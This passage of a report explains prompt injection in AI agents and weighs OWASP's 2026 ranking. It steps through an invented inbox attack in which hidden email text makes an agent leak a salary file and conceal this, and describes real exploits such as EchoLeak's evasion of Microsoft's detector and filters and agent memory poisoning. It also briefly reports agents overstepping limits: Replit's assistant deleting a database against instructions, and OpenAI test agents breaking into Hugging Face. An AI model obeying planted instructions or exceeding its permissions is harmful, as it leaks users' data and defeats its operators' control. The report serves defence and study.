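# Prompt injection in AI agents: why it is ranked the leading risk, and how much of it detection tools catch

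## What prompt injection is and why agents are exposed to it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, a program that generates text. The attacker writes instructions into text that the model will read while it works, and the model follows them instead of the user's instructions. The attack doesn't require a password or a bug in the code, and a few sentences of ordinary language can be enough.

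Prompt injection has the largest consequences for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as an email account, a web browser or a shell that runs commands. A successful injection makes a chatbot write a bad answer, but it may make an agent leak a record or move money. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats injection in agents primarily as a question of who may authorise an action, and only secondarily of what a model may say. In October 2025, just after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, the company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a post (quoted in Simon Willison, *Prompt injection*, 2025).

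### How an agent assembles what it reads

An agent consists of a model and a controller, the ordinary program around it. The developer writes a system prompt, standing instructions that describe the model's job, the tools it may call and the format for calling them. When the user types a request, the controller combines it with the system prompt and runs the model on the resulting text.

If the model's reply is a tool call, the controller runs the tool, appends the tool output to everything the model has read so far, and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model answers the user instead of making another call. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) lists user prompts, conversation history, tool calls and tool observations as the usual parts of this accumulated text.

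The developer, the user and a stranger's web page deserve very different amounts of trust, but the model receives their text as one sequence of tokens and processes all of it with the same layers, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out. Developers usually use tags to divide the sequence into roles with different levels of privilege, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes. The system prompt takes priority over the user, and the model should treat tool outputs as information, never as instructions. But the tags are also tokens in the sequence, and whether the model gives them their intended weight depends on what it learned in training.

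### An attack on an inbox, step by step

Suppose an office worker has an agent with three tools: one reads her mail, one opens files on the company drive, and one sends mail. (The example is invented, and it leaves out the wording an attacker would use.)

1. The worker asks for a summary of the morning's unread mail.
2. The model generates a call to the mail-reading tool. The controller runs it, and twelve messages come back, which the controller appends to the text.
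3. Eleven of the messages are ordinary. The twelfth comes from a stranger and looks like a routine query about an invoice, but under the signature, in white letters on a white background, it carries some sentences meant for the assistant. They ask for a copy of the salary file to go to an outside address, and for the summary to leave this out.
4. The model must now produce its next step from a text that contains a request from the worker and a request from the stranger. If the stranger's sentences weigh with it as an instruction, it generates a call to open the salary file and then a call to send it.
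5. The controller runs both calls. They are correctly formed, and the agent has permission to make them.
6. The model writes the summary.

The worker sees a tidy summary of twelve messages, including the invoice query. Unless her software displays the agent's tool calls, or she happens to check her sent mail, she has no sign that anything else happened.

The company had several chances to prevent this. Its mail system could have removed invisible text, or a detector (a program that checks text for injections before the agent reads it) could have held the message back. The model could have treated the hidden sentences as part of a stranger's letter and continued summarising. The controller could have blocked access to a salary file during a task that required only reading mail, or held the outgoing message until the worker approved it.

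The injection was present as soon as the twelfth message entered the text, but the attack succeeded only when the file left the company. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes these two events because a program trained to detect injected instructions may reveal nothing about whether the model will follow them. If the model had read the message and ignored it, there would still have been an injection to detect, even though the attack had failed.

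In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) built a test application that could read mail, look up contacts and send messages. An email containing instructions led the model to forward those instructions to people in the address book, so the message could spread from one assistant to the next. The application held only prepared material and could not reach real systems.

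Criminals have since tried a more modest version. On 7 October 2026 the security company Barracuda published an analysis of one such phishing campaign, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. The emails contained an ordinary phishing message for the person and hidden text for the AI assistant that summarises their inbox. The hidden text could lead the assistant to present the email as legitimate or urgent, so that the person would open it. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

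The harm an injection can do grows with the agent's tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Forcepoint, who consider a browser assistant that can only summarise low risk, and one that can send email, run commands or make payments a high-impact target. An assistant that only summarises can still cause harm. Barracuda also describes an invoice email whose hidden text told the summarising assistant to add a false priority action, a change to a supplier's payment details. The assistant has no access to the bank account, so the attack relies on a reader trusting the summary.

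### From direct to indirect injection

Riley Goodside posted several of the earliest well-known examples on Twitter on 11 September 2022, using GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. They involved no hidden text and no third party. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a passage from English into French, but the passage was an instruction to ignore the translation and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after he added a warning to the prompt that the passage might be designed to trick it.

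A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection". He saw that developers were already building products this way, by adding a customer's text to their own instructions. Within the week, people were attacking a Twitter bot that a recruitment start-up had released, which used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work. They soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten the president.

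In these cases the attacker is the person typing, and the attack is a *direct* prompt injection. But if an application fetches text from elsewhere, an attacker with no access to it can target an innocent user by leaving instructions where the application will fetch them. Greshake and colleagues named this *indirect* prompt injection in February 2023, and the inbox attack above is an example.

An attacker can plant a prompt injection on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, or email it directly to the target. A short injection can also make the model fetch a longer one. Attackers can even trick users into pasting an injection into the model themselves, which blurs the line between direct and indirect injection because the text arrives in the user's turn but was written by the attacker. Narisetty and colleagues count the system prompt and what the user types as trusted and everything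 else as untrusted, including web pages, files, other agents' output and the agent's own stored memory. They concede that labeling the user's turn as trusted can be wrong when it contains pasted text.

Besides their own test applications, Greshake and colleagues attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. They put instructions into the hidden comments of a web page on their own machine and opened the page beside the assistant. In one session the assistant coaxed a user posing as a journalist into giving his name, then urged him to follow a link that contained it. The injected text had set the goal but not the tactics. Injections against the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot worked less well and lost much of their effect inside larger programs. The experiments demonstrated that indirect injection was possible in products people were using, but did not measure how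 often it works.

### Injection and jailbreaking

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which is getting a model to break the rules its developer trained into it, such as by persuading a chatbot to explain how to make a drug. Willison (2024) complained about this confusion and defined both terms. Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text to untrusted text.

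The inbox example shows why the difference matters. The request to forward a file is a problem only because of who made it. Forwarding files is an everyday task, so even a model that handles requests about drugs and weapons perfectly has no reason in its safety rules to decline.

Sources still disagree on whether jailbreaking counts as prompt injection. OWASP, the software-security foundation whose ranking of risks puts prompt injection first, counted it as a form of prompt injection in its 2025 edition, according to Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*. Ye and colleagues include a jailbreak only where the user's text impersonates a more privileged role. An injected prompt can also contain a jailbreak. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but let the same kind of text through when it came from a web page. Because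 definitions differ, a figure for "prompt injection" may include attacks that involved no third party, so it is worth checking what was counted.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after an older attack, SQL injection. Many websites keep their records in a database that accepts commands in a language called SQL. If a careless developer builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a user name, the visitor can type characters that end the name and begin a new command, which the database executes.

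The parameterised query fixes this flaw. The developer sends the command with a blank where the name belongs, and the database works out the command's structure before the name goes into the blank. Nothing in the name can then become a command, so the database does not have to recognise an attack. Narisetty and colleagues draw a general lesson from this and from similar flaws in web pages, which is that structural changes ended them when better detection of malicious input did not.

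In 2022 Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, with one channel for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already accepted an instruction and an input separately, and that injections in the input still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that such "parameterized prompts" looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

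In December 2025 guidance titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that security staff who know SQL injection tend to expect that prompt injection can be fixed in a similar way. A database executes instructions and stores or looks up data, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions or mark which passages are data, but the underlying technology has no built-in distinction between the two.

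David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can usually fix this flaw, but David C thinks they may never fully fix it in language models. He advises developers to make attacks less likely and less harmful, and to consider not using language models in systems where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

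### What the structural argument establishes

Role tags could provide a boundary, and Ye and colleagues tested how much they affect the model's internal processing. They wrapped identical web text in each of five role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to identify which tag surrounded the text. Because the text was always the same, the probe could learn only the tags' effect on the activations.

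They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening, with the open model gpt-oss-20b. It gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in tags that marked it as the user's words, so the result depended on the style of the passages and hardly at all on the tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most.

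Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove the limit mathematically. Suppose a judge sees only the model's internal representation of some text and must decide whether the source was trusted or untrusted, each being equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the representations of trusted and untrusted text never overlap and 0 if they are distributed identically. A perfect judge requires no overlap whatever. At a TV of 0.9 the best possible judge is still wrong one time in twenty. To this they add an argument about training: a developer can train a model on finitely many phrasings, there is no end of ways to phrase a thing, and so correct behaviour on the phrasings in training cannot certify the rest.

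The proof is weaker than its headline claim that perfect prevention is impossible. It assumes that two sets of representations overlap in the model's deeper layers. The supporting measurements, from one small model, give distances between the sets, which do not by themselves show that they overlap. The property in the proof also differs somewhat from immunity to injection, because it requires only that an agent's decisions to authorise something depend on what untrusted text means and not on how it is encoded. An agent that obeyed every planted instruction, in any spelling, would meet this requirement. The argument about training does hold up, and it is enough to support the main point that, without a mechanism that enforces separation, good results on known attacks do not guarantee protection against the next one.

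That claim is about guarantees, so models can still get much better at resisting attacks. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that defences differ in practice, and when they tried five familiar injection techniques on two small models, both models refused every time. Ye and colleagues planted ordinary injections in a web page that an agent had to summarise. The agent uploaded a secret file in 0–2% of attacks with every model but one, which had a rate of 26%. When they added text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. The models were hard to fool with familiar attacks but still could not reliably tell who had written a piece of text.

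A low attack success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can try many times. Willison argued in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that a protection that works in 99% of cases only delays the exploit. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The same protection is quite useful against someone who sends a single email and moves on.

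Pant and colleagues exempt three kinds of design from the argument: models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate components, models in which untrusted text cannot reach the parts that control actions, and systems in which an external program decides what the agent may do. No one yet knows whether a useful model can be built with such a separation inside it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation of instructions from data as a key research problem but adds "if attainable".

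Thacker (2025), who looks for security flaws for a living, argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that the attention to the model is partly misplaced. He estimates that in about 95% of cases the real flaw is what the application lets the model do after an injection succeeds. His position is closer to the NCSC's than his title suggests, since he too allows that injection itself may be unavoidable. But it makes application developers responsible for the fix. The developer of a mail assistant cannot redesign the language model but can decide whether the assistant may send a file to a stranger.

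There are three places to defend an agent against prompt injection. The model's developer can train it to give less weight to instructions in tool outputs. A detector can flag suspicious text before the agent reads it. The system around the model can restrict which actions the agent may take and which data may reach them, so that the agent's security depends less on recognising the injection.

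## Expert rankings: why prompt injection is placed first

The best-known ranking of security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs) is the Top 10 for LLM Applications. It is published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that also ranks the risks to ordinary web applications. Practitioners again voted prompt injection into first place in the third edition, which came out in early August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

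Earlier editions relied on the vote alone. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) describes them as the consensus of hundreds of practitioners on which risks matter most. In 2026, OWASP for the first time combined the vote with a record of what had gone wrong.

According to ReversingLabs, a software-security company, OWASP built this record by collecting 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, programs that sort the incidents by type of risk. About 14% of the incidents lacked enough detail to sort, which left 6,639. In the final ranking, the vote counted for three-quarters and the incidents for one-quarter.

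The project leaders deliberately gave the vote more weight than the incident data because they regard the list as a consensus product and did not want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgment. The data's one-quarter weight was still enough to move an entry by a tier where the vote and the incidents differed widely. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that OWASP had enough data to influence the result.

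Some of these records are incidents only in a loose sense. A vulnerability database lists flaws in particular products, and researchers often report a flaw before any attacker has used it. A high count may therefore mean only that many people were looking for flaws. Communications of the ACM notes that an ordinary software project with a long history of fixed flaws is not necessarily less secure, because finding flaws takes effort and new tools make some kinds easier to find.

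### The order in 2026

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by another security company, lists the entries' new and previous ranks.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application exposes private or confidential data |
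| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Models, data or components from outside are unsafe |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts training data or the model itself |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or disrupts the service |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | People or programs act on output that is believable but wrong |
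| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Outsiders extract the system prompt, tool descriptions or other hidden text |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search layer that retrieves documents for the model |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

Unbounded consumption rose the most, by four places, because voters now give more weight to the cost of running models. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and in this case the incidents supported the vote. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when OWASP first drew up the list, but that by 2026 agents with memory, tools and permissions had become the norm. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, doubts that excessive agency should rank so high,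 arguing that an AI system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own security gaps.

Improper output handling fell furthest, even though its entry now covers more. Advait Patel, a security engineer, says it fell because everything above it became more urgent. The list ranks risks relative to one another, so prompt injection could have stayed first even if it had become much more or less dangerous since 2025.

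The first entry is also broader than the attack on an inbox described earlier. The definition given in Infosecurity Magazine includes input from legitimate users as well as attackers. The 2026 edition added instructions hidden in images or audio, and injections that persist in an agent's memory. People who voted for prompt injection were voting for all of these problems, of which indirect injection against agents is only one.

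### What the weights do

If OWASP had ranked the risks by incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten, which means at least ten other kinds of risk had more recorded incidents. The published list has room for only nine risks besides prompt injection, so OWASP must have left out at least one of them.

An invented calculation shows how a risk can come first under these conditions. Suppose each risk receives a score from 0 to 100 for votes, V, and another for incidents, I, and the final score is

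S = 0.75 V + 0.25 I.

All the scores below are made up for illustration.

| Risk | Votes | Incidents | Final score at 75/25 | Final score at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 95 | 5 | 72.5 | 50 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 65 | 75 | 67.5 | 70 |
| Misinformation | 25 | 90 | 41.25 | 57.5 |

A one-point lead in the vote offsets a three-point deficit in the incidents. Prompt injection leads disclosure by 30 points in the vote, so it could trail by up to 90 points in the incidents without losing first place, and it trails by 70. With these numbers, it would lose first place if the vote counted for less than 70%, and it would come last of the three at equal weights.

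The result also depends on whether the formula averages scores or places. Suppose OWASP had kept the same weights but averaged places, with the lowest average winning. A risk that came first in the vote and eleventh by incidents would average 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A risk that came second in both would average 2 and take first place.

Invicti, ReversingLabs and Help Net Security all give the weights, but not the formula for turning votes and incident counts into a ranking. ReversingLabs and Invicti also differ slightly on what decided first place. ReversingLabs says the three-quarters to one-quarter weighting determined every final position, while Invicti says prompt injection stayed first mainly because of OWASP's explanation for its low incident count. If Invicti is right, the ranking depended on the project leaders' judgement as well as the arithmetic.

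### Why the records contain so few injections

OWASP's explanation is a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If so, the public count understates a risk that organisations are spending heavily to hold off.

This explanation is plausible, since a company that blocks a hundred malicious emails has no successful attack to report. But it requires the defences to work rather well, and Wilson himself gives reason to doubt that. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Invicti takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working, yet it calls injection through images, audio and video mostly undefended, so good defences can't explain a shortage of those incidents.

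Effort alone doesn't reliably lower an incident count. Companies also work hard to protect confidential data, yet sensitive information disclosure still ranks high by incidents. Attention can even raise a count, because researchers look for well-known types of flaw and report what they find. Defensive work may well have reduced prompt injection incidents, but the low count isn't evidence of this, since several other causes would produce the same count.

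**Under-reporting** is one of them. A company can't report an attack that nobody noticed, as in the inbox example, and it might prefer to keep quiet about one it did notice. Vulnerability databases are also not well suited to prompt injection, because they are designed for flaws that the maker of a particular product can fix. A developer who considers injection a limitation of all language models may see no reason to file a report.

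Another possibility is that the injections are in the records under other names. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes OWASP's diagram of the ten risks, which shows how this could happen. The diagram has three rings. The outer ring contains the ways an attack gets in: prompt injection, the supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring contains weaknesses that pass the attack on and make it worse, including excessive agency. The centre contains the final harms, which are disclosure of data, excessive consumption of resources, and misinformation.

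*OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language guide to the list, explains that excessive agency can turn an injection from a wrong answer into a data leak or a dangerous action. The inbox attack involves three risks. The stranger's email is a prompt injection, the agent's freedom to send company files to any address is excessive agency, and the leak of the salary file is a disclosure. Someone reporting the attack will probably start with the leaked file and may never find out why the agent sent it.

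A classifier that had to choose one label for that report could reasonably choose any of the three. Thacker thinks the real flaw usually lies in what the application lets the model do, which would favour excessive agency. This ambiguity is consistent with the high incident counts for disclosure and excessive agency, but it doesn't prove that injections caused those incidents. Users also leak data by accidentally typing it into a model, and an agent with too many permissions can do damage without any attacker. If OWASP's classifiers could give a record several labels, misfiling would explain much less of the gap.

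The voters may overrate prompt injection because it is the oldest and best-known security problem specific to language models, and so comes to mind easily. Miessler, in *OWASP Top 10 lists are art not science*, describes OWASP's lists in general as the work of "a few security experts doing the best they can" with limited data and a spreadsheet. He says the results are usually very good, but complains that the data and formulas hide how much of the work is judgement. Some of OWASP's sponsors sell protection for AI systems, which is a reason for some caution, but hundreds of people contributed to the list and nothing in these accounts connects the sponsors with the vote.

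Votes and incident counts can differ without either being wrong because, as Patel points out, votes measure what practitioners are worried about and incidents show what has already caused harm. A count weighs a chatbot's rude reply the same as the theft of a customer database, while voters can consider severity and future risks. If agents have only recently become common, as London suggests, some of the older records come from software that could do much less damage. For these reasons, a security team might sensibly rank prompt injection first even if successful attacks were still rare.

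### The opposite case: misinformation

Misinformation ranked low in the vote but near the top by incidents. Incidents had a quarter of the weight, which was enough to lift it from ninth place to seventh. The entry covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that seems believable to a person or another program.

The project leaders consider misinformation a security problem because a model's wrong answer can now lead directly to a wrong action. Its output may trigger a tool call, become part of a program, authorise an action or instruct another agent. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that files an urgent report about a serious flaw that does not exist, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time. Invicti thinks the voters were judging misinformation by how people used language models in the past.

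The count for misinformation is also high because misinformation needs no attacker and the output itself is the evidence. A person who acts on a false answer can often discover the mistake, show the answer to others, and record it in a database of AI harms. A successful injection, however, may leave a normal answer on the screen. Even if the two problems were equally common, there would probably be far more records of misinformation.

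This makes it hard to judge the vote by the incident record. Security practitioners may have neglected misinformation because they are used to thinking about attackers. The record may also overstate misinformation relative to harms that are harder to see. Both could be true, and the list's compromise of ranking misinformation seventh doesn't show how much each contributes to the gap between the vote and the record.

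### Data that could settle the question

OWASP could test the misfiling explanation by having people label the cause of each incident in its existing records separately from the harm. If prompt injection caused many of the disclosures and unwanted actions, much of the gap would disappear. Records that don't give a cause would need their own category, because assigning them to the most familiar cause would reintroduce the voters' opinion.

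OWASP has let outsiders check such work before. It put the raw data and analysis for its 2017 list of web risks on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Methodology and Data* reports data from 23 contributors covering about 114,000 applications. Larger contributors often supplied two counts, one of every instance of a flaw and one of the applications in which they had found it at least once. Dividing the second count by the number of applications tested gives the share that had the flaw. A collection of incidents lacks that total, so it can't show what share of applications had an injection.

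To test the defence effect, researchers would need to count both attempted and successful attacks on similar applications with stronger and weaker defences. If OWASP is right, attempts should be common everywhere, and successes much more common where defences are weak. If even poorly defended applications saw few attempts and few successes, it would seem more likely that the voters overrated the threat.

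To measure under-reporting, auditors could take a random sample of agents' logs, look for injections that nobody had noticed, and check how many had reached a public database. Laws on incident reporting may help a little, but only once someone has noticed the attack. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* mentions two European rules: DORA, which gives organisations four hours to report a major incident, and NIS2, which gives them 24 hours to send an early warning.

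OWASP could also ask voters separately how often they think each risk occurs and how much damage it does. A single ranking combines these judgements, so a voter who thinks injection is rare but disastrous can give it the same rank as one who thinks it happens every day. Audited figures could show that the second voter is wrong about frequency without weakening the first voter's reason for ranking injection first.

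### Catalogues that do not rank

Other organisations describe the same risks without ranking them, so their publications don't show whether prompt injection matters more than, for instance, a poisoned model. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a framework for managing AI risks and a companion document on generative AI, NIST AI 600-1. All three help an organisation identify risks and plan its response.

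An appendix to OWASP's 2026 list maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and both NIST documents, so a security team that already uses one of them can find the corresponding entry. The mapping doesn't show that these frameworks rank prompt injection first, since a framework can include a risk without treating it as the most serious. The World Economic Forum's 2026 survey doesn't show that prompt injection ranks first either, because its 87% figure concerns AI vulnerabilities in general.

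### The separate list for agents

One of the nine frameworks is OWASP's own Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. OWASP (2026) describes it as a peer-reviewed framework of the most critical security risks facing autonomous and agentic systems. The list for LLM applications covers a model that serves as a component inside an application. OWASP refers readers to the agentic list when the model can call tools, keep memory between sessions and cause effects elsewhere.

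The first entry on that list is Agent Goal Hijack, in which an attacker changes the agent's goal. Prompt injection is one way to do this, as in the attack on the inbox. Corrupting the model's training data might have a similar effect. So OWASP ranks prompt injection itself first for language-model applications, but its top risk for agents is one possible result of prompt injection.

In June 2026, OWASP linked prompt injection more explicitly to agentic risks in version 2.01 of its report *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*. The previous year's edition had described plausible threats, while this one gathered vulnerability records, vendor advisories and breach reports for nearly every category of agentic risk. Help Net Security reports that OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its agentic list, but doesn't name the six. It describes injection as the technique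 common to most of the incidents.

Two months later OWASP announced that injection was too rare in its incident data to make the top ten. The two statements can be reconciled, because the reports cover different systems. The June report is about agents, and most of its new attack data comes from coding agents, which make up 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks. The August data covers all language-model applications. The reports may also classify their evidence differently. If injection can lead to six kinds of failure, a report that counts incidents by kind of failure will split injections across six categories, while a report that counts them by cause will group them together.

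The June mapping therefore makes misfiling a more credible explanation for the low count in August, but it doesn't establish how often injection happens. It links injection to six of the ten categories, and a category is included whether injection causes nearly all of its failures or only a few. Supporting the headline's claim that injection drives most failures of agents in production would require a count of incidents by cause, which the article doesn't give.

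## Incidents and field scans: what happens outside the laboratory

OWASP's records don't establish how often prompt injection happens in real use. Other evidence comes from case reports, which each describe one flaw or attack in detail, and from field scans, which search large numbers of web pages or prompts for planted instructions.

Case reports are easy to misread because researchers attack real products to get them fixed, and headlines about their successes look much like those about crimes. For each case, it therefore matters whether anyone was actually attacked and whether the flaw has been fixed.

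### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, published it in June 2025. When an employee asks Copilot a question, the software searches the mail, files and chats she can open, then adds the most relevant passages to the text the model reads.

The attack began with an email, which anyone who knew the employee's address could send. She didn't have to click on anything in it. When she later asked Copilot about a subject the email appeared to cover, the search retrieved it together with the company's own documents, so the stranger's instructions and the confidential material reached the model in one piece of text.

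The instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in that text. An attacker could therefore reach whatever Copilot had retrieved for this employee, which was limited to material she could open herself.

The model's answer included an image whose web address contained the stolen information. A browser displays an image by requesting it from its address, so the employee's browser sent the information out as soon as the answer appeared.

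Microsoft had defences at several of these points, and the researchers had to get past each one:

- A detector screened incoming text for injections. The researchers wrote the email as if its instructions were meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI assistant, and the detector let it pass.
- Copilot removed links to outside addresses from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
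- The page that displayed the answer accepted images only from approved addresses. The approved list included Microsoft's own services, and one of those could pass a request on to an outside server.

The detector's failure is the most instructive of the three. People often email each other instructions, and a sentence asking the reader to look something up is usually harmless. This one was dangerous because a model with access to company files would read it, and that is hard to detect from the wording.

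EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the demonstration was published, and said it knew of no affected customers.

### A coding agent, a browser assistant and an agent's memory

Cursor is a program for writing software with an agent that can run commands on the programmer's computer. The programmer can list safe commands that the agent may run without asking for approval. Help Net Security explains that the flaw CVE-2026-22708 let an attacker tamper with the environment in which the agent ran its commands, so that a harmless command on the list, such as one that shows a project's branches, delivered the attacker's code. An injection could get the agent to do the tampering, and the agent would then run the listed command without asking.

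Researchers found this flaw too, and it has no known victims. Cursor fixed it in version 2.3. The flaw shows how defences that restrict an agent's actions can fail, since a list of permitted commands protects the programmer only if each command does what its name suggests.

Four more demonstrations followed within about ten days in July 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) first describes one involving Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Researchers at Manifold Security found that any other extension in the same browser could make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether a click came from a person, so an extension could fake one with six lines of code.

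Manifold rates the flaw as high in severity, and as critical if the user has allowed the assistant to act without asking. The model carried out a task that its own developer had written, but the identity of the requester was forged. Because the attack didn't depend on planted text, better recognition of injected instructions would not have helped.

Another of the July attacks poisoned an agent's memory. *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), published the same month by Check Point Research, part of the security company Check Point, describes how such an attack can work. A user without special privileges sent a series of ordinary messages to an OpenClaw agent on Discord, a chat service. The messages gradually filled the agent's long-term memory with notes that it trusted. Eventually it ranked this user's requests above its own rules and ran a false "system update", a command it had refused before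 the messages began. The update gave the attacker control of the computer.

Check Point says this was a slow rewriting of memory and "not a prompt-injection trick". OWASP's 2026 definition covers injections that persist in memory, so it would include this attack. A detector that examines messages one at a time may miss an attack like this one, which is spread over many messages. This was also a demonstration. It is unclear whether the developers have fixed either this weakness or the one in Claude for Chrome.

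### Injections that people have used

Memory manipulation also occurs outside the laboratory. According to Check Point Research, Microsoft reported 50 cases from 31 companies, which were legitimate businesses that wanted assistants to recommend them. The companies had put "Summarize with AI" links on their pages, each containing a hidden instruction. A single click was meant to make the user's assistant store a note to treat the company as a trusted source.

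The victims here are hard to identify. A user who later asks for buying advice may get a biased answer, but she may never learn of it, and her loss would be hard to quantify.

Criminals have used prompt injection in real phishing attacks. Barracuda analysed one such campaign in October 2026, and Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026) mentioned phishing campaigns with indirect prompt injection in its bulletin of 25 May. This does not establish that the hidden text changed what any victim did, since the emails in Barracuda's campaign also carried ordinary bait for human readers.

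### Incidents that are often counted as injection

Lists of attacks on AI agents mix prompt injection with several other problems. For example, the largest incident in Help Net Security's article on injection is the compromise of LiteLLM, a software package that many agent frameworks use to connect to language models. In March 2026 attackers obtained the password-like token that let LiteLLM's developers publish new versions, and released two versions with a back door. People and programs downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times during the three hours these versions were available.

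This attack was real and large, but it was not a prompt injection. The back door was ordinary program code that would have run the same way even if no language model had read it. The same is true of postmark-mcp, a tool that connects agents to email. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions, then added one line of code that sent data elsewhere.

Two flaws that Check Point Research found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are closer to borderline cases of prompt injection. In one, a settings file inside a project could run an attacker's command as soon as the agent opened the project. In the other, an attacker could route a programmer's session through their own server and collect access keys. Both flaws let a stranger's file take over the agent, as injection does, but the program around the model applied the settings file directly, so the attacker did not need to manipulate the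 model. That also made the flaws easier to repair, and Anthropic patched both.

In a breach of Mexican government agencies, the attacker put hacking instructions into a file that his own coding agent read at the start of every session. This was jailbreaking rather than prompt injection, because the attacker was the agent's user.

Some incidents involve no attacker. In 2025, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a prompt injection.

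Help Net Security reasonably discusses the Replit case together with injection, because an attacker could exploit the same excessive permissions. A company deciding what its agents may do should worry about both. But estimates of how often injection occurs have to exclude cases like Replit's, which include some of the best-known agent incidents of the past two years.

### Five searches for planted instructions

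Scans can find attacks without waiting for somebody to report them. In April 2026 Google published a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that stores copies of billions of web pages each month. That same week Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a close reading of ten injections on live sites. Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had published *Fooling AI Agents* in March, drawing on the company's data. Check Point Research looked at prompts instead of web pages.

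*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports the most detailed scan, which processed about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive and did not come from a security company's products.

| Scan | What it searched | Size of the search | Main figure | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Archived web pages, mostly static and in English | 2–3 billion pages a month | Malicious injections up 32% from November 2025 to February 2026 | Develops AI models and agents that read the web |
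| Sewani | Live web pages containing one of four phrases | Not given | 10 injections | Forcepoint sells a service that blocks such pages |
| Unit 42 | Web pages in Palo Alto Networks' security data | Not given | Shares by purpose and technique, without totals | The article lists four protective products |
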